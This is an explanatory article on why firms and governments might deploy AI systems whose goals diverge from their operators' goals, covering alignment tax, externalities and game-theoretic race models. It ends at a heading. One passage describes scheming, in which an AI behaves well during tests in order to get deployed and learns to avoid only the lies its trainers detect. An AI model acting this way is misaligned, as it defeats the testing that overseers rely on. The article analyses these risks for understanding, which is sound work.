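# Competitive and political pressures to deploy AI systems whose goals diverge from their operators'

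## Why anyone would deploy an AI system that does not share their goals

Companies, armies and public offices increasingly hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some have *divergent goals*, which researchers usually call *misalignment*: they reliably pursue outcomes that the organisation using them did not intend and would not endorse. An organisation may deploy such a system by mistake. It may also be partly aware of the problem and deploy the system anyway, because a rival is about to release something similar, the system earns money in the meantime, or an official wants a quick result. AI safety therefore depends on competition and politics as well as engineering.

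### The basic terms

A system can fail without having the wrong goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a share-trading program that loses money because it was wrong about a price, which makes it incompetent rather than misaligned. He defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives, and it typically looks competent. It resembles an employee stealing from the company more than one giving a bad presentation. Misalignment does not have to be dramatic. Carlsmith imagines a program running an electricity grid that, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns its designers meant it to supply.

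The *operator* is the organisation or official that decides to use a system and is responsible for it. The operator of a city bus route is the bus company, regardless of who built the bus. In AI, the builder and the operator are often the same firm, especially in *internal deployment*, where a company uses a model it made. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about internal deployment.

*Deployment* is the point at which a system moves from development and testing to influencing the world, whether directly or through people who follow its advice. A medicine reaches the same point when it goes from clinical trials to pharmacies. With software the point can be less clear, because a developer may give access to a few customers first and more later.

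The *alignment tax* is the extra time and money a developer spends, and the capability it gives up, to make a system safe. Technical papers often use a narrower measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the drop in a model's general test scores after safety training, while *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful a model becomes on harmless requests. The broader definition matters more for release decisions, because a delay of some months can hurt a company more than a slightly lower score.

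Finally, an *externality* is a harm that a decision causes to people other than the one who makes it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, uses the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the buyer, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase.

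### The puzzle of the unsafe plane

A US airline passenger's risk of dying is now less than 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Carlsmith uses aviation to explain the main objection to his own worry, which is that a technology can be very hard to make safe without anyone using it unsafely. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying, certainly after the first accidents, rather than keep dying in crashes. Likewise, if nobody could give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, we should expect the robots to sell poorly rather than kill many cats.

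Operators have no reason to adopt a system that plainly ignores what they ask of it, so the question is why they would release one that only appears to work. Aviation had two advantages that AI may lack. Crashes are visible, and the industry had decades to notice what was going wrong in service and change it, learning first from accidents and later from reports that staff can file anonymously and without punishment. An AI system may pass its tests with the fault intact, and if the first serious failure is large enough, there may be little room to learn from it.

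### What the decision-makers weigh

Suppose a company has a finished system that will act against the company's intentions in some situation it will actually encounter. In Carlsmith's framework, the decision to deploy it depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose if it is aligned and if it is not. He developed the framework for advanced agents that make plans and might seek power over people, but it applies just as well to the grid program and the town it neglects.

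A company can be wrong about whether its AI system shares its goals for ordinary reasons. It may have tested too little or with poor tools, or conditions after release may differ from those in the laboratory. A company that has never seen this kind of failure is also unlikely to look hard for it. Finally, a system might behave well during tests *because* they are tests, a possibility discussed separately below.

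The motives for deploying an AI system include profit, power for the firm or the country, prestige, the momentum of scientific work, and the good the system might do, such as curing a disease. Competition adds two more, keeping up with a rival and deploying a system before someone worse does. A misaligned system can still provide several of these benefits. It may earn money for years before it meets a situation in which it goes wrong, and its operator may expect any trouble to be small, rare or easy to contain.

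The deterrents to deploying such a system are the risk of an unreliable product that nobody buys, lawsuits, fines, a damaged reputation, harm to the decision-makers and their families, and concern for others. Anyone who thinks the system is probably aligned will give all of these less weight. A mistaken belief and a bad incentive can therefore both favor deployment, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which one led to it.

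### Four conditions that favour a bad decision

It can be rational for an operator to deploy a system even when doing so harms everyone else on balance. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the energy but bears almost none of the harm from warming. Competition strengthens the incentive to deploy. A developer that would spend another six months on safety if its lead were secure may decide not to for fear of losing that lead. Its rivals must then take more risk or fall behind, and if they take more risk, the first developer has a reason to cut safety work again. Askell and colleagues point out that the firms end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. A price war has the same structure but benefits customers, whereas competing by cutting safety work harms the public, and the firms themselves may prefer that it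 had never started.

Formal models of such races show when the spiral should occur, though the pressure is easy to observe directly. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public while competing hard with each other and trying to outpace Chinese developers.

When many organisations can build a certain kind of AI system, the least cautious of them may determine whether it is deployed. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize. Similarly, the first to deploy a system that might be unsafe will tend to be whoever underestimated the risk or minded it least. Over time, if spending on safety leaves less money for capability, careless developers may also grow faster, and the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

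To explain why people would use something they had reason to distrust, Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and do intellectual work in exchange for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning strategies for a business or an army. They do not care about being helpful for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would take power, for instance to get more food. At first their keepers contain them well.

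Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. A senate candidate who takes their advice beats one who refuses, and a company that won't consult them falls behind one that does. Nobody has to be foolish or malicious to make these choices. Each use gives the chimpanzees a little more influence and places them in situations their keepers never rehearsed.

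This is a persuasive argument about temptation, but it does not show that AI systems will have goals like those of the chimpanzees, because the story assumes they will. It also leaves out that developers can shape a system's objectives during training more than any animal breeder could, though still imperfectly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about temptation without assuming that the machines have hidden intentions. As systems prove effective, companies come under more pressure to adopt them, states see more strategic need for them, and individuals find more personal benefit in them.

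An AI system that must be deployed to achieve its goals could behave well in tests so that it gets deployed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* uses the term *scheming* to mean covertly pursuing misaligned goals while pretending to be aligned. If this happens, good test results are much weaker evidence of alignment, because a scheming system would produce them too. Training can make the problem worse, since a model penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers detect.

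It is much less clear how often to expect this kind of deception. Carlsmith calls it a fairly specific behaviour. The system needs objectives that reach far enough ahead to make release worth waiting for, it has to benefit enough from release, and it has to deceive people who are looking for deception. Cruder versions should appear first in weaker systems, much as children lie before they can do it well. Deception makes testing harder, but even a system that was perfectly well-behaved in the laboratory, without any deception, can go wrong after release when it meets something new.

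### What pulls the other way

Drug companies also race, because the first to patent a treatment can make a fortune and every month of trials delays the income. Yet safety standards in the pharmaceutical industry have not generally collapsed, and both Askell and colleagues and Carlsmith treat this as a serious objection to any simple story about competition. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, legal liability and customers' choices together make it unprofitable for a firm to let its standards fall too low. They allow for other explanations, such as the possibility that leading a technological race is often the wrong strategy, in which case the pressure to cut corners was never so strong.

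Latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies of business find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. In that kind of race, a leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to trade safety for speed than one whose rivals are close behind.

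The market can punish unsafe products directly. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost the company an estimated $20 billion, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Buyers who can judge safety pay less for a dangerous product or refuse to buy it, and a firm that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades has a reputation to protect. Its staff may also object to building something harmful. In AI, part of what makes a system safe also helps it sell, because a program that misunderstands instructions is a poor product.

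The alignment tax can also be low. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic examples to the data a model first learns from. This needs no new algorithm and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capability. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques like this than ones that disrupt their training process or weaken the model. If a technique's alignment tax is low enough, developers have much less reason to skip it, even in a close race.

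How far these restraints apply to AI depends largely on how much customers, courts and regulators know about the systems. A hospital cannot inspect a neural network for bad objectives any more than a passenger can inspect flight software, and customers cannot reject a product over a risk they cannot see. Lack of information also weakens liability. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find that many AI developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who is liable after an accident. Even when liability is clear, a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, and Askell and colleagues expect firms to give too little weight to disasters beyond that limit. Regulators can act before the harm occurs, but they need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes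 one country's rules may be able to move to another.

Carlsmith's estimates allow a substantial chance that the restraints will work. In 2021 he estimated a 40% chance that safe versions of the advanced agents he considered would be much harder to build than unsafe versions that still looked attractive to deploy. That estimate assumed that such agents become possible and that there are strong incentives to build them. He called all his numbers unstable, and a year later he raised his overall estimate of catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%.

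### A worked example

A made-up example shows how these forces combine. A firm has built software to run electricity grids. If the software works, the firm gains $10 million. If it fails, the firm loses $20 million, and society as a whole, including the firm, loses $1 billion. The chance of failure is 5%.

The firm has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 20. Its expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so it deploys. The firm has judged the risk correctly, but society would lose 1,000 in the same 5% of cases, which makes its expected result 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. This counts the firm's gain as society's only gain, and large benefits to customers would raise society's figure.

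If the chance of failure is *p*, the firm's expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is one third. The firm would therefore accept up to a 33% chance of a disaster that costs society a hundred times what success is worth. If a rival is going to deploy and holding back would cost the firm 5 in lost business, deploying beats holding back until *p* reaches one half. The firm now accepts a higher risk, even though the system is no safer and the firm values human life and property the same as before.

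| The firm's situation | Gain from deploying rather than holding back, at a 5% chance of failure | Chance of failure at which deploying stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 20 if the system fails | +8.5 | 33% |
| Loses 20, and holding back costs it 5 | +13.5 | 50% |
| Must pay for the harm, but owns only 100 | +4.5 | 9% |
| Must pay for all the harm, 1,000 | −40.5 | 1% |

The third row shows the effect of the limit on liability, which is that a court can take no more than the firm has. The threat of losing everything makes the firm far more careful, but it still deploys the system.

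If twenty such firms each have an independent 5% chance of failure, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all twenty built on the same underlying model with the same flaw, the chance of any failure could stay at 5%, but all twenty would then fail together. The expected number of failures is one in either case, but twenty simultaneous failures would be a catastrophe for society and much harder to correct than an isolated accident.

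### Not knowing, doubting and knowing

Full liability would stop this firm only if it estimated the chance of failure correctly. If its engineers believed the chance was 0.5%, the firm would expect to gain about 5 even if it were liable for the whole 1,000, and it would go ahead. This is *unknowing* deployment. Heavier penalties help here only indirectly, by making more testing worthwhile. Better tests, outside inspection and sharing bad experiences address the mistaken estimate itself.

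Deployment under doubt is probably more common at the frontier of AI, where evidence about a system's objectives is seldom conclusive. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has described how he would decide whether to pause, in remarks a reader quoted beneath *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He would carry on if there were good evidence that a system was safe, and stop if a system able to do unlimited harm showed concrete signs of malign intent. In between, he thinks the big question is "what can you accomplish by pausing?" An announcement might lead other companies to stop or governments to regulate, or the other companies might laugh and keep going. On this view, a firm's decision under doubt depends partly on how it expects its rivals to behave, which it cannot learn by testing its own system.

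Carlsmith has since faced a version of the problem himself. He now works at Anthropic on the constitution for its AI model, Claude, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop AI far beyond human ability at present is that someone else may do it anyway, and he adds that people can easily misuse this justification. He also accepted shares in the company, while acknowledging that those who choose safety over sales may lose money by doing so.

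The strength of the argument that "someone else will do it anyway" depends on what the other party would do. In the invented example, if a rival would take over exactly the contracts the firm gives up, society faces the same 5% chance of failure whether or not the firm holds back. But if the rival would deploy its own system either way, and the two systems fail independently, the firm's restraint lowers the chance of at least one failure from 9.75% to 5%. People who make this argument rarely say which situation they think they are in.

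In *knowing* deployment, the operator expects the system to act against the operator's intentions at some point but uses it anyway, because the profit comes first, the harm looks containable, or the harm will fall on others. Carlsmith thinks even widespread knowledge of the problem might not prevent this. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. The comparison is imperfect because an AI failure could be quicker and easier to trace to its source, and could hurt the people who caused it. Those differences should make knowing deployment rarer than knowing pollution, at least where the possible harm is severe, but they offer less protection against small harms spread over many users.

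### Five questions for any case

The Boeing 737 MAX, an unsafe plane that entered service, shows what to ask about a deployment: who decided on it, what they gained, what they knew, who bore the harm, and what stopped it. Boeing made the decision, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, certified the plane. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Boeing knew that one of its test pilots, in a simulator, had taken more than ten seconds to respond when software wrongly pushed the plane's nose down, although federal guidelines assume four, and it withheld that result. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the plane only after the second.

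## Mathematical models of developers racing each other

In the worked example, the grid firm lost a fixed amount of business if it held back. A real rival also decides how careful to be, and its decision depends on what it expects the firm to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, can describe this. Most of the models below describe a *race*, a contest in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving later. Solving them means finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

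### How far ahead the leader is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

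A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working system and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working system, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose half the value of success if a competitor succeeded first has an enmity of 0.5, even if it does not hate the competitor.

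Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader succeeds, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking pays when

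*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or, after rearranging, *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. The leader would end up with about 0.2, half of what it gets by taking the bigger risk. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster to 20%, while raising enmity to 1 with the original lead increases it to 80%.

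### More teams and more information

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams expects to win with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Cutting safety, *s*, by a tiny amount then raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the expected loss at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams rises. A team with many rivals probably wasn't going to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

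The same paper gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, they produce these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
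| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team in that position only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting its safety level a little. But if two teams know that they are level, the smallest cut decides the race, so each has a reason to keep cutting until no safety is left.

Both patterns have exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two teams that each know only their own. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With *µ* = 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

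The value of *µ* may matter more than either of these. When it is close to zero, skill hardly counts, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gives teams little advantage, which amounts to lowering the alignment tax. They also recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

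### Racing for a prize with negative value

The teams in that model trade speed for safety, but they have no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between the two as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm's arrival.

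When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, each firm puts a larger part of its share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of AGI to the firm that achieves it changes from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

In an invented example, winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, and whichever firm wins has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A losing firm faces the same risk without the chance of a prize, so it can expect −20. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0. But once a firm is sure that someone will build it, it would rather win than lose. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita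 work. She says that a firm that stays out of the market still suffers the catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In this model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can improve safety because each firm can spend on safety as well as speed, while above it they intensify the race and make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

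A firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals should then slow down too. In the invented example, suppose one firm convincingly reduces its chance of causing a catastrophe to 5%. A rival's expected loss is now only 5 if it loses to that firm, but still 12 if it wins at the old level of risk. The rival no longer has a reason to rush past the safer firm and can put more effort into safety itself. The commitment has to be credible, since a firm that only announced restraint could profit by racing in secret while its rivals relaxed. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private developers.

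UChicago Harris also reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that this could explain why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up. The executives' behaviour also fits a less flattering explanation, that established companies want rules that keep newcomers out.

### How much a common rule would slow the race

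The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a shared speed limit. In the model, three companies each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and *capability research*, which produces stronger AI systems. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that misalignment becomes more likely and harder to contain as systems grow stronger, and that a resulting catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three own.

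Two forces make the companies go faster than they would if they decided together. Gan calls one the *hazard externality*. When a company speeds up, it endangers all three companies' stakes but counts only the danger to its own. The other is the *contest* for commercial leadership. A company that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize without making the total prize any larger.

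Gan calculates how much risk a month's delay would have to remove for a company to accept it. The three companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in accumulated hazard, a measure close to probability when the numbers are small. That reduction only offsets the cost of waiting a month for their money. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the reduction, so it would need 0.75 points. The contest between the companies adds another 7.5 points, bringing the total to about 8.3. A company deciding alone would therefore refuse a month's delay that removed 5 points of hazard, although the three acting together would accept it.

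The racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under Gan's common rule, every company puts the same share into this research, chosen to maximize their combined payoff. That share is 0.06%, which almost stops capability research, so the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

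#### What Gan assumed and what he fitted

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, and Gan presents them as a scenario. He also assumes that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, that computing power doubles every six months, and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value.

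He then fitted three other quantities to those assumptions. He set the overall level of danger so that full speed gives 75%, and the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this to 40%, a figure also taken from the worked example. Finally, he adjusted the importance of arriving early until the companies chose the assumed 50%. At the fitted value, a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

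The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if AI companies raced this fast, and what would happen under other rules. It is not evidence that they do. The 69 months, the 6% and the results below are outputs of the model, not observations.

If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule still reduces it, to 3.8%. The importance of the contest is less certain. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed before the hazard externality, but only 39% if it is removed afterwards. In the 25% case, the average across the two orders is 44%, so the hazard externality is the slightly larger cause. If the starting chance is below about 12%, or the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the companies choose the assumed 50%.

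Going slowly helps only because it gives safety research more time to catch up. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and even companies acting together would not slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race shortens the time available for safety research at each level of capability. It adds that tests for dangerous behaviour lose much of their value if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when the results are bad.

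#### One careful company, and audits without a speed limit

When one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace alone, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement if the rule bound all three. This only partly supports the idea that restraint spreads. In Gan's model, a small step back by one company makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps regardless, and speed up if the prize is small. His main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where rivals ignore a small step back and respond only to a large one.

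Safety requirements that don't limit speed can lead companies to race faster. In the model, if every company must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing companies raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The same share for safety under a common speed rule would reduce it to 4.1%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

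| Three companies | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One adopts the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All must spend 25% on safety, with speed left free | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The audit result depends on the assumption that safety spending changes the appeal of speed only by making speed less dangerous. An audit that could delay a release would also affect speed directly, which this calculation leaves out. It also leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the race. A company that can sell its current model profitably may be less desperate to reach the next one.

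In Gan's model, if every company immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its own research on the shared danger. Both forces would disappear, and the companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. Gan calls this an ideal case. Real publications are late and incomplete, and foreign competitors can read them too.

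### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected than that both did. Many people describe AI development this way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses. The measure has no term for catastrophe, so no amount of danger can make pausing worthwhile. The paper omits this term because it considers defeat by a rival an immediate risk and misalignment a future one.

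A philosophy teacher who posts as Ikaxas on the forum LessWrong disputes the whole description in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two sides can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. Winning with a safe system is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs both sides *D*, and any system that someone builds has a probability *p* of causing one. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Pausing is therefore the better choice when

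*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, *p* has to be above 50%. If it is nine times as bad, *p* only has to be above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1%. Ikaxas notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

Above the threshold, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to build if it expects the other to build. An agreement to pause could then hold without punishments if each side could verify what the other was doing.

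That last condition is demanding. If the other side is building anyway, the chance of catastrophe in Ikaxas's model is *p* whether or not you join in, so the catastrophe doesn't affect your decision and only the wish not to lose does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches its much gloomier conclusion by similar reasoning. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and in which even the risk of extinction does not restrain them. The two sides of this dispute therefore agree more than their titles suggest. The size of the catastrophe is a reason for restraint only if your restraint might change what the other side does.

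The threshold also depends on what each developer believes. A developer who puts the risk at 1% and values winning highly will build even if every other developer faces a stag hunt. The chance that at least one developer thinks this way grows with the number of developers, which is the winner's curse from Carlsmith's argument.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that fast development is poor evidence about incentives. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Observers cannot tell from the hurry whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Similarly, a developer might race because speed is in its interest, or because it has misjudged its interest. If it has misjudged, better evidence about the danger could change its behaviour, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma it would not.

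#### When firms can watch and respond

The developers in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment in response to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily in the background. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until such a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

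How the firms behave depends on the risk. When the risk is low, two profit-seeking firms earn more if both race than if both keep pace with safety ("pacing"), so they face no dilemma, although the disaster could also hurt people who have no share in the profits. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

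In the model, the lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A risk of 0.9 falls between them, so both outcomes are possible. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would get 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival caught up, so it races. If it expected the rival to slow down too after catching up, it would slow down. Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries, and so does a smaller reward for capability.

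Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's models only once they are released publicly, some time after they exist internally, a firm could build up a hidden lead before its rival had any reason to react. At intermediate risk, pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases the danger, but their teams choose only once, so they can use it only to see how close their rival is. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to check that the rival is still holding back, and to speed up if it isn't. The repeated version looks closer to an industry that releases a new model every few months. Even there, transparency may have limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows development but introduces instability near the end, when one side might break away.

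The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a poor default model, but rejecting it does not show that developers will cooperate. The outlook can even be worse under a different model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), both players get higher payoffs in a single round if both are unsafe, and individual and joint interests conflict only once the accumulated risk is counted.

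### Whether customers pay for safety

All of these models assume that safety takes a developer time or money and wins it no business. But customers may prefer safer systems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies that use the model to answer customers' questions, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such accidents rarer.

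The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add whatever safety training they want and compete for customers. Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to spend on safety. With two agencies whose services are partial substitutes (halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale), lower costs are worth a third more to the agency that has them than to the industry.

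The same force drives Gan's companies to race. In both models, a firm spends more than is best for the industry on whatever takes business from its rivals. That is speed for Gan's companies and reliability for Tsoy's travel agencies. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends heavily on what wins customers.

Even in the travel market, more competition can reduce total investment in safety, because it lowers each agency's profits and therefore the return on safety training. The supplier may also invest too little, because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. The agencies might be willing to pay it jointly for a safer AI model, but they negotiate separately, so they don't make that payment. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety would increase investment, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

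This answer to the race models has two large gaps. Tsoy assumes only one main supplier, so nobody is racing to build the most capable model. He also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only ordinary errors, which the agencies pay for and which more safety data can reduce. A catastrophe could destroy the company that caused it along with its customers, and no agency could win business afterwards by having been more careful.

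*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It expects fierce competition to produce considerable spending on preventing many kinds of accident, though this is often hard to tell apart from spending on quality. But it argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Divergent goals can cause problems of either kind. If a booking agent keeps choosing the wrong flights, customers will complain and its developer will have a strong reason to fix it, but fixing a fault that appears only in a situation no customer has met yet wins no sales.

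## An experiment with people in a simulated AI race

The race models predict what developers would do if they worked out their best move. To see what people actually do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid pairs of strangers to race each other in an online game, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They preregistered their main hypotheses, filing them before collecting any data, and the data supported none of them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general willingness to take risks did not predict how often they played unsafely. The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis afterwards.

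### The rules

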